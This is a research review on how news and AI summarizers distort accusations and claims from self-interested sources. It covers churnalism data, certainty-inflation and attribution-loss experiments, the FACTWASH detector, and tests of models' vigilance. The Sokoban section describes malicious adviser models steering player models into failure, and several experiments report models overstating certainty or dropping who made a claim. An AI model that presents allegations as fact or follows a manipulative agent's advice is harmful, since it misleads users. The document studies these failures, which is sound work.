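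Accusers also issue press releases. A regulator that announces a lawsuit wants to appear effective to the public, and police often supply the first account of a crime. AP's 2024 stylebook added a chapter on criminal justice that covers how to treat initial police reports, according to the Gateway Journalism Review.

### How much British newspapers copied

Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate*, examined how much British journalists relied on material others had written. They sampled 2,207 domestic news items from the Guardian, the Times, the Independent, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and 402 from radio and television, from two separate weeks in March and April 2006. For each item, they searched for news agency copy and publicity material on the same subject and judged how much of the item came from it.

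The newspapers credited only 1% of items to a news agency. But 30% of items repeated copy from agencies or other media almost word for word, and another 19% came mainly from such copy. Press releases and other publicity supplied all of the content in 10% of newspaper items and most of it in 9%. Publicity often reached the news through agencies. Of the 259 items that seemed to come entirely from publicity, 47% closely matched agency copy.

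Overall, 60% of newspaper items came wholly or mainly from agencies, other media or publicity. This figure combines reused journalism with publicity. A newspaper that reprints an agency story without credit hides part of the story's origin, but the agency usually has no stake in the story. The 19% of items that came wholly or mainly from publicity is more relevant to self-interested claims. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted only publicity they could trace, and a further 13% of items looked like publicity but could not be matched to a release.

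*The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, the full report of the research by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, describes how a news agency used a pension company's press release. The company, Friends Provident, had commissioned a study of adults in their thirties who live with their parents. The Press Association, the main UK agency, wrote a story about it in which every quotation and all but one of the facts came from the company's publicity. The agency attributed the research and named the company that had paid for it, but it reported a forecast as something already happening. The company had said that parents and children "will increasingly be moving back in with each other", and the agency wrote that young people "are increasingly returning to the family home".

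Reporters can also attribute a claim without checking it. The Daily Mail ran a story about heavy drinking that made clear it came from a society of gastroenterologists, but the reporter consulted nobody else. Among newspaper stories with a single main source, half added no other information or views of substance, and only 19% added them thoroughly. The researchers also examined 112 newspaper articles built on specific factual claims and found no corroboration in 70% of them. These articles were a small part of the sample, and a reporter may check a claim without mentioning it in the story.

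*'Churnalism' or journalism* (Stabe, 2008) describes how the journalist Nick Davies used the research to argue that much newspaper work had become "churnalism", meaning copy recycled from press releases and agencies. Lewis and colleagues put more of the blame on workload, estimating that national newspaper journalists were producing three times as much copy as twenty years earlier.

The evidence is now twenty years old and covers five newspapers in one country. The researchers didn't measure how often newspapers reported an accusation without saying who made it. But crime was the most common subject, at 20% of newspaper items, and many of those stories drew on police statements. Some accusations therefore probably reached print in the same way as the pension company's forecast.

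### Exaggeration in health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the scientific papers behind them, and 668 resulting news stories. Having the original papers let them measure more precisely how claims changed. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving readers more direct advice, making a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or applying animal research to people.

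The scale for causal claims runs from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", through "might increase" and "can increase", to "increases cancer risk". Moving a claim up this scale resembles presenting an accusation as more certain, because the writer keeps the subject of the claim but removes the doubt.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, using 348 releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Two people coded every item independently, which the first team had done for only about a quarter.

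| Exaggeration | Year of release | Releases exaggerated | News exaggerated if the release was | News exaggerated if the release was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal research applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

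The result for causal claims held up almost exactly. About 81% of stories were exaggerated after an exaggerated release and 18% after an accurate one, which makes exaggeration about four and a half times as likely. Sumner and colleagues express this as an odds ratio of about 20, which is easy to misread. It compares the number of exaggerated stories for each one that was not, which was about 4.3 after an exaggerated release and about 0.2 after an accurate one.

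The result for advice was not confirmed, and Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggeration may explain why. For example, if scientists link chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the coding counts the warning as exaggeration. The drop in releases that apply animal research to people may have happened because most of the universities had by then signed an agreement to be open about using animals.

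Neither study shows that press releases cause exaggerated news, because the press officer and the journalist might each exaggerate an exciting result independently. The scientific paper used as the baseline can itself overclaim or be too cautious. Bratton's team shares many members with Sumner's, but Bratton and colleagues report that a separate Dutch group found the same strong link in 129 university releases.

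Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage in either British study, though in the Dutch one they were about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. In an experiment with trainee journalists, neither a stronger causal claim nor a caveat affected which releases they thought newsworthy. Press officers therefore seem unlikely to lose much coverage by being accurate. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer causal overstatements in releases after the 2014 study, though this doesn't prove that the study caused the drop.

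### Errors that arrive with the source

An AI system that summarizes the news can make errors or repeat those in its sources. Suppose a newspaper shortens a news agency's story about Quillmar and drops the words "the regulator alleges". An agent that reads the newspaper and writes "Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk" has reproduced its source faithfully. A tester would need to compare the agent's sentence with both the newspaper story and the regulator's complaint to find the missing attribution and tell whether the agent or the newspaper dropped it.

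A model that rewrites an accurate source should be compared with journalists working from accurate press releases. In the two British studies, journalists exaggerated in 18% and 16% of stories when the release was accurate. Across all stories, 39% and 49% made a stronger causal claim than the scientific paper, but those totals include exaggeration that was already in the release. All four figures come from health news, and neither the Cardiff research nor the health studies give an equivalent rate for accusations.

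Copying also makes it harder to count sources. Reuters tells its journalists that two or more sources are better than one, but if an agent finds Quillmar's safety claim in five newspapers, all five may have copied the same press release. Lewis and colleagues traced stories to a common origin by comparing their facts, wording and quotations with agency copy and press releases. An agent could make the same comparison before treating the five newspapers as independent.

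## Experiments on whether models keep the source and the doubt when they rewrite

In these experiments, researchers choose a source text and ask a model to rewrite it. If the source has an attribution such as "the regulator alleges" and the rewrite doesn't, the model dropped it. Outside such experiments, finding out whether a newspaper or an agent dropped those words means tracing the claim back through several texts. Most of these experiments use scientific findings, medical reports or invented conversations, and only a few use legal documents.

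### Changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often a rewrite sounds more or less certain than its source. Five models each paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the findings as New York Times stories and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. Another model compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. In one case, a radiologist had listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for something on a scan, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

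Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model, and rewriting them as news changed 44% to 75%. The rates for radiology were lower, at 13% to 38%. By the same judge's ratings, 24% of the news sentences that people had written about the scientific findings changed the certainty. This comparison is rough because the writers may have had more information and different aims, but it suggests that the models were not just imitating science journalism.

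Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but the larger models varied. In news rewriting, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty in 50% of cases and lowered it in 20%, and Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%, but GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%. Lowering certainty is also an error. For example, if a jury found that a defect caused a fire, writing that the jury "suggested" it understates the verdict.

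Belem and colleagues noticed that the smaller Claude and Gemini models often replaced the original hedge with phrases such as "researchers have discovered". Such a phrase would pass a check for attribution because it names a source, but it presents a tentative result as established. Similarly, "The regulator has revealed that Quillmar hid tests" would present an allegation as established.

A research agent may rewrite a claim several times before it reaches the report, so Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output five times. Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but in radiology reports it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. The radiology reports had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words, so there may have been more for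 each rewrite to remove. News stories about lawsuits also contain many such markers, but Belem and colleagues did not test legal text.

People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judge matched the group's average better than a typical member did. The overall rates are therefore more reliable than the judgment of any one sentence.

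### Findings that become too broad

A summary can also apply a finding too broadly. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to see whether the summaries dropped the limits on who or what a result covers, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a particular group of young patients. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

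A similar error with the Quillmar verdict would be to write "a jury found that Quillmar's batteries are defective". This correctly attributes the claim to the jury and presents it as a finding, but applies it to the whole range when the jury's finding covered only one pack.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases when summarizing medical abstracts, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT models and DeepSeek as in summaries by human experts. The researchers counted grammatical changes without judging whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so some of these overgeneralizations may be harmless.

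Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues instead told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of news rewrites with changed certainty from 64% to 42%. The instruction to keep the original certainty mostly removed the bias towards raising it, but many individual rewrites still raised or lowered it.

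The two studies also had opposite results on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the lowest setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. They tested different models and errors, so no one can recommend a single setting for both errors.

### Losing the speaker

A model can keep the certainty of a claim but lose its source, as when it rewrites "the regulator is certain that Quillmar hid tests" as "Quillmar hid tests". *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, calls this a viewpoint distortion because the summary presents whatever the speakers said as fact. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes the same problem in newsroom tools.

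In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon also tested which step removes the hedges. The test used mem0, one of the two memory products that had kept an outdated promotion on record. Kwon gave it a hedged remark in five wordings and tried four models for the rewriting. Each model removed the hedge from at least four of the five wordings. A control system that stored the conversation word for word kept every hedge, which suggests that rewriting causes the loss.

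Another product, Zep, stores facts as links between people and things. Kwon tested it on twelve invented people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it dropped the source from all twelve attributed claims and turned eleven of twelve rumours into facts. Losing the source is a problem when reporting lawsuits, because an allegation is usually a confident statement by a named accuser ("the regulator alleges"), without a word like "probably" that Zep would keep. Zep did store the original remark alongside the new fact, so an agent could still check it.

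Whether a hedge survives a rewrite may also depend on its style. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summarizing Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges and added a smaller number of formal ones. If the same happens with legal material, a summary could drop more of the doubt from a witness's "I think it was the battery, maybe" than from a lawyer's "the evidence suggests".

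### Looking for lost words automatically

*FACTWASH*, also by Kwon, is a study of factwashing and a free tool for detecting it. Factwashing can remove who said something, how sure they were or when it was true. The rewritten claim may be *uncorrectable*, because its basis is gone and nobody can check it, or *falsely confident*, because the hedge or attribution is gone.

The tool matches each stored sentence to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. It then runs seven checks. If it can't find a match, it labels the sentence "uncheckable" and does not pass it.

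| Check | Source | Rewrite it should flag |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Quillmar did not admit wrongdoing. | Quillmar admitted wrongdoing. |
| Condition | Quillmar will replace the pack if an inspector finds a fault. | Quillmar will replace the pack. |
| Hedge | The pack may have caused the fire. | The pack caused the fire. |
| Attribution | The regulator alleges that Quillmar hid tests. | Quillmar hid tests. |
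| Time | In May 2024 a jury held Quillmar liable. | A jury held Quillmar liable. |
| Missing inputs | Five of 50 packs caught fire, or 10%. | 10% of packs caught fire. |
| Broken total | Three fires in 2020 and four in 2021 make seven. | Three fires in 2020 make seven. |

The tool uses word lists to recognize negations, conditions, hedges and attributions, so that it can detect when one is lost. Kwon tested the lists on sentences other researchers had labelled by hand. *Precision* is the share of a detector's hits that are right, and *recall* is the share of the real cases that it finds. Suppose a text has 20 attributed sentences and a detector marks ten, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 9/10 = 0.90 and its recall is 9/20 = 0.45. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.60 here. F1 stays close to the lower number, so a detector with poor recall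 gets a low F1 even if its precision is high.

| What the word list looks for | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

These scores measure only whether a word list recognizes a signal in a sentence. They aren't scores for language models, and they don't show how often a rewrite loses a signal.

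Kwon's tests used 105,596 labelled sentences from older research. BioScope (Vincze and colleagues, 2008) marks negation and speculation in biomedical text, and the Szeged Uncertainty Corpus extends such labels to other subjects, including news. For attribution, Kwon used a collection by Newell, Margolin and Ruths (2018), who marked the speaker, the attributing words and the content of each claim in 1,008 political news articles. Pareti's earlier PARC 3.0 also covers attribution but uses licensed newswire. The labels record that somebody said something, but not whether it was an accusation or what stage a case had reached.

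Kwon explains the gap between negation and attribution by how many ways English has to express each. English has a limited number of common negation words like "not" and "never", but a writer can attribute a claim with "according to", "in the regulator's telling", "court papers accuse" or a phrase nobody has used before, so no list of attribution terms can be complete. Kwon added three missing terms to the negation list, which raised recall from 0.88 to 0.94, and then found no more that met a rule set in advance. The same process raised recall for attribution only from 0.42 to 0.49. Kwon's claim covers only explicit negation words, since "failed to" and "lacked" can deny something without a word like "not".

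In another test, Kwon wrote some unusual hedges and attributions and added forty terms to the tool's lists to catch them. Recall on those phrases rose from 25% to 92%. Recall was only 14% on a second set of fourteen phrases, written afterwards. More work on the lists raised that to 29%, as the tool caught two more phrases. One was "sources say", which it had missed because its list contained "said" and "says" but not "say".

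A small language model recognized more of these phrases. When Kwon asked it whether a single sentence contained an attribution, recall rose from 45% to 60% on a sample of 200 sentences, with about the same precision. For hedges, recall rose from 62% to 79%. But when the model was allowed to add warnings about real stored memories, it found no more bad ones, and all three warnings it added were wrong.

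Even a perfect attribution detector would miss a rewrite that turns an allegation into a finding, such as changing "the regulator alleges" to "the regulator found". To catch this change, a tool would need to distinguish between the verbs or have a separate labelled field for legal status.

### What the 55% and 7% mean

In *FACTWASH*, 11 of the 20 bad memory entries from conversations had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim, compared with two of the 29 from email. The abstract gives these rates as 55% for conversational hearsay and 7% for business email, which are percentages of the bad entries, not of all entries.

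The emails came from the public archive of Enron, a failed US energy company. A language model turned them into 1,415 possible memories. Kwon labelled 101 of these without seeing which ones the tool had flagged, and 94 were usable. Kwon deliberately included a larger share of flagged memories than the full set did, so 29 out of 94 is not an estimate of how often memories go wrong.

The other 27 bad email entries contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. For example, someone emailed Lynn and Steve to ask whether the logistics department could build a report, and the memory recorded that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics. In this set, lost attribution was a minor problem compared with claims the source did not support. An ordinary factual check is designed to find these, though it can miss them too.

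Kwon built the conversations to contain hearsay and treats 55% as an upper limit for that setting. News about lawsuits also contains many second-hand claims, so it may resemble the conversations more than it resembles the email, but Kwon didn't test such news. Even in the conversations, nine of the 20 bad entries had some other fault.

Kwon did all of this work alone, including the labelling. When Kwon relabelled 40 entries without seeing the first labels, only 28 got the same label. Kwon also has an interest in the tool looking useful, but reported several results that count against it. Only about a third of the tool's warnings on the email entries were right. On machine-written news summaries, it blocked 37.5% of the sentences that three annotators had all judged free of errors.

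### Belief, knowledge and fact

To report an accusation correctly, a model has to separate what someone says from whether it is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested a closely related skill with 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, and asks "Do I believe that?" The answer is yes even if the claim is false. On false claims, the models answered correctly 54.4% of the time about the user's own beliefs and 80.7% of the time about someone else's. Other tasks tested whether the models understood that nobody can *know* something false.

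Neither "believes" nor "alleges" commits the writer to the claim that follows. "James believes that the battery is safe" can be accurate even if the battery is dangerous, and "the regulator alleges that Quillmar hid tests" can be accurate even if Quillmar hid nothing. "Knows" does commit the writer, so "the regulator knows that Quillmar hid tests" would present the allegation as fact. Unlike a belief, which is a state of mind, an allegation is a public act, so anyone can check the complaint to see whether the regulator made it, whatever the regulator privately believes.

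Suzgun and colleagues later tested 24 models in a larger version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025). GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about what the user believes fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

Some coverage of this study misstates its finding. The journal's press release, as reproduced in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), correctly says that models may fail to acknowledge a user's false beliefs. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* introduces the release by saying that the models failed to "correct the false belief", which is nearly the opposite. The models were asked only what the user believed, so a model could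 answer wrongly because it corrected the belief.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) investigated why this happens, using ten newer models and 18 phrases, including "I was told" and "I read online". With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", while with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was higher on false claims. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models checked whether the claim was true in 43% of answers. When the claim was false, they were right 25% of the time in answers where they checked and 76% of the time in answers where they didn't.

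Telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs. The models could evidently do the task but had often been judging whether the claims were true instead. Nguyen and Salim tested only models with public weights, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

These tests can detect a model confusing belief with truth only when the claim is false. If the claim is true, "yes" is the right answer to both "Do I believe it?" and "Is it true?", so a model that mixes up the questions still answers both correctly. A model that repeats a plausible allegation as fact might therefore do well. The tests also use claims that are clearly true or false, whereas a model usually has no way to know whether a disputed accusation is true. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's own view of a scientific claim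 and whether its rewrite made the claim more or less certain. Poor results on the belief questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will drop attributions when it summarizes.

### Summaries of lawsuits

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared case summaries by 12 models with summaries by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the parties, rulings, appeals and settlement terms. The models worked from the documents of 100 US civil rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%, and most of the others also left out more than they got wrong. Settlements were among the hardest items. A summary that omits a settlement can make a finished case look ongoing, even if every sentence is correct.

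Longer case files made the problem worse. Reading the documents in pieces and filling in the checklist along the way raised recall by an average of 28 points over the leading models' summaries. Those models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The *GAVEL* checklist separates what a party asked for from what the court ordered, and a private settlement from a court order. But its item for the facts of the case covers only the events and evidence behind the legal claims, not whether a court has found that the events happened. "Guards beat the prisoner" could therefore match "the prisoner alleges that guards beat him", unless the model comparing them treats the two as different.

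Other studies give examples of models confusing an argument with a ruling. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested commercial legal research tools in spring 2024. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had recognized a law as unconstitutional. In fact, a defendant had argued this and the court had rejected the argument. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, one summary stated that the Supreme Court had dismissed a case and then that it had refused to dismiss it. These examples show that such errors occur, but not how often.

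None of these studies directly tests whether a model distinguishes a complaint from a judgment. An experimenter could test this with two versions of a document that share the same names, dates and events, except that in one a plaintiff alleges that Quillmar hid tests and in the other a court finds that it did. A third version could add that an appeals court overturned the finding. A model would fail if it summarized all three as "Quillmar hid tests", which omits the legal status, or if it wrote "allegedly" every time, which hedges regardless of the source.

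### From controlled rewrites to real reports

Experiments like these are good at identifying causes because they leave few other explanations for differences in the results. Kwon could compare rewritten memories with exact copies, and Nguyen and Salim could change one instruction and keep the questions the same.

These experiments don't measure how often real research reports turn allegations into facts, because the experimenters chose the texts. Belem and colleagues selected half of their radiology sentences because those sentences contained markers of uncertainty, and Kwon wrote remarks full of hearsay. A research agent chooses its own pages, and some of them will already have lost the attribution. The agent may also quote the original wording or find a second source that restores the missing context. To measure the rate, researchers would need to sample finished reports and trace each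 accusation to its source document.

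## Experiments on whether models discount self-interested sources

An agent can attribute every claim correctly and still trust a self-interested source too much. Suppose a report says "Quillmar calls its pack the safest home battery on sale" and, two paragraphs later, recommends the pack because it is safe. The first sentence is correct, but the recommendation treats the company's praise as if it were a laboratory test result. To avoid this mistake, an agent also needs motivational vigilance, which means taking a speaker's motives into account when deciding how far to believe them. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to test whether language models have this vigilance. They compared the models with an equation for how far a sensible listener should believe a speaker who has something to gain.

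### What praise from an interested speaker is worth

The equation comes from psychology, where three of the same researchers had used it to study people. It assumes that speakers choose their words for the effect on the listener. If the listener responds with some action *a*, such as buying a battery, the speaker values the outcome at

joint reward(*a*) = λ × listener's reward(*a*) + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward(*a*)

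Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (cares only about their own gain) to 1 (cares only about the listener). The probability that the speaker makes a remark rises with the joint reward they expect from it, in proportion to *e* raised to the power β × expected joint reward, where β measures how reliably the speaker picks the remark that serves their aims. The listener then compares how likely this speaker would be to make the remark if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false.

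Some invented numbers show the effect. A buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that Quillmar's pack is good. To the buyer, a good pack is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A speaker can say "buy it" or "don't buy it", and expects the buyer to obey. β is 2. A neutral tester earns the same fee whatever the buyer does and mostly cares about the buyer, so its λ is 0.8. Quillmar gains 1 from any sale, and its λ is 0.2.

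For a bad pack, the tester values a sale at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8. Quillmar values the same sale at 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, so it still prefers to sell.

| | Neutral tester | Quillmar |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reward from selling a good pack | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Joint reward from selling a bad pack | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the speaker praises a good pack | 83% | 88% |
| Chance that the speaker praises a bad pack | 17% | 77% |
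| Buyer's belief that the pack is good, after praise | 83% | 53% |
| Buyer's belief that the pack is good, after a warning | 17% | 34% |

The tester's praise raises the buyer's belief from 50% to 83% (0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.17)). Quillmar's praise raises it only to 53%, because Quillmar would probably have praised a bad pack too. A warning from Quillmar moves the buyer's belief by 16 points, compared with 3 for its praise. Courts admit statements against interest for a similar reason.

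Benevolence and incentive have separate effects. A tester who cared as little about the buyer as Quillmar does, but had nothing to gain from a sale, would raise the buyer's belief to 60%. The full model also allows for a listener who is unsure of the speaker's benevolence and rewards, by averaging over the possibilities.

### Advice, referral fees and YouTube advertisements

The first experiment tested whether models treat advice differently from information they get by spying. Two copies of a model played a game in which each looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more were blue. The second player saw harder pictures with the same answers. After making a first guess, it received either a number the first player offered as advice, which could be a lie, or the first player's actual estimate.

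GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards the other player's real answer, which they had spied, than towards that player's advice. They also moved further when the players shared the prize than when they competed for it. In the original human study, people moved only slightly further towards a spied answer (37% of the way) than towards advice (34%). When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they moved further towards both the spied answer and the advice, usually more than 60% of the way.

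Among company documents, a press release is closer to advice, while an internal email disclosed in a lawsuit is closer to an answer the other player didn't mean to share.

In the second experiment, every speaker gave deliberate advice. A model read that someone had recommended a credit card, a drug or a house. The person recommending the credit card was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000, giving 16 combinations. The doctors recommending a drug had taken up to $10,000 from its maker, and the estate agents stood to earn a commission of between 1% and 20%. The model rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much the speaker cared about the listener and how much the speaker would value the payment. Wu and colleagues used these trust and payment ratings in the equations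 to predict the model's ratings of the offer, then checked how well the predictions matched the actual ratings.

The third experiment used 300 randomly chosen sponsored segments from YouTube videos. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the brand names, then asked three models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. They repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives".

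The table gives each model's correlation with the rational model. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the predictions, and 0 means they are unrelated. The ranges for advertisements cover four prompt wordings.

| Model | 16 speakers | Advertisements | Advertisements, told to consider motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
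| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | not tested | not tested |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | not tested | not tested |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | not tested | not tested |

With the 16 speakers, the four non-reasoning models in the table also had correlations above 0.9 with people's answers. Three small open models did worse, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.61 with the rational model. DeepSeek-R1's low average combines two very different scores, 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when a user described receiving one and asked for help. A research agent reads its sources directly but does so for a user, so it is unclear which result applies to it.

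These correlations measure whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. A model that trusted every company far too much, and rated every product accordingly, could score close to 1. A low score means that a model's opinion of the speaker was only weakly related to its opinion of the product.

No correlation reached 0.2 on the advertisements. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material in a real advertisement distracts the models, and shorter transcripts did produce better results. In one version of the test, GPT-4o scored 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero on the longest. But an advertisement also contains facts about the product, and a model that based its rating on those would depart from the equation without being gullible. The payments probably also varied less, since every YouTube channel had a sponsor, whereas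 in the credit card scenario some speakers earned nothing and others $1,000. The researchers compared the ratings of advertisements only with the equation, not with people's ratings, so people might have scored badly too.

The added sentence improved results for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, eight of them by a statistically significant amount, but the best result was still only 0.31. A press release on a long web page is more like the advertisements than the credit card scenario, because the agent isn't told what the speaker stands to earn.

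Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The result is encouraging because governments that spread such stories are self-interested sources. However, a model can reject a false story because it has read a rebuttal, without considering who gains from the story. The result may therefore not extend to product claims, most of which have no rebuttal for a model to find.

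### Advisers who want the player to fail

Unlike a model that rates a credit card in one answer, a research agent takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested vigilance over many steps with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

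One language model played a puzzle while another advised it in plain language. The adviser had the correct solution, so its own skill at the puzzle didn't matter. Benevolent advisers tried to help, while malicious ones tried to waste the player's moves or lead it into a position with no way out. Players normally knew only that the advice might or might not be useful, but in a third condition the researchers told them that the adviser might be trying to make them fail. Five models each played ten puzzles with each of the five as adviser.

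With helpful advice, players solved 88% of puzzles on average. With malicious advice they solved 37%.

Robinson and colleagues scored vigilance from −1 to 1. A player gained a point for following good advice or resisting bad advice, and lost one for doing the opposite. The researchers left out cases where the player did what the adviser wanted both with and without advice, because nobody could tell whether the advice had made a difference.

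| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance | Vigilance when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Being good at the puzzle did not guarantee that a model would resist bad advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast could both solve nearly everything alone, but GPT-5 resisted most of the bad advice and Grok 4 Fast followed most of it. The warning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal but barely helped DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. An instruction about biased sources might therefore work for one model and fail for another.

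The researchers also measured how much text the models produced while reasoning. Models that could solve a puzzle alone needed more reasoning to solve it despite bad advice. When bad advice caused them to fail, they had generally reasoned less than they did alone. An agent that finds a clear answer on a company's website may similarly stop checking, though an experiment with Sokoban puzzles can't show that it does.

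The game differs from research in two ways. A malicious adviser wants the player to fail, while a company that praises its battery wants to sell it and would prefer that it work. The player can also test every piece of advice against the board, but an agent reading that a battery is safe usually has no comparable way to check.

### How models judge a whistleblower's motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how people and models judge a whistleblower's character and motives. (This is Xiaoyan Wu, not the Addison Wu of the advertising experiment.) In the scenario, a physician learns that a colleague is billing for services he never provided, and either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's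 character and motives on a six-point scale. Five models gave the same ratings while playing the part of people of similar ages and backgrounds.

Most of the models broadly matched people's judgments of when the physician had behaved well, but not their judgments of his motives. On average they rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and his sense of duty 0.70 points higher. They rated his self-interest 0.91 points lower and his wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. Every model rated a physician who reported the fraud as more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, whereas one of the human groups rated him as no more eager to help and somewhat more hostile.

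*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, among them Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Anyone can download Gemma, so Wu and Shi could also study its internal activity. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a concept in that activity, on short texts that stated a person's motive outright. They then compared the probes' readings just before Gemma gave a rating with the rating itself.

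Gemma's ratings matched the internal readings for self-interest and the wish to harm, so the probes detected no suspicion that the ratings left out. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal readings. When the physician reported to the hospital, concern for others measured 0.05 internally and 0.79 in the rating, on a scale where 1 is the level in texts that state the motive. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma's failure to attribute malice and its overrating of good motives have different causes and need different remedies.

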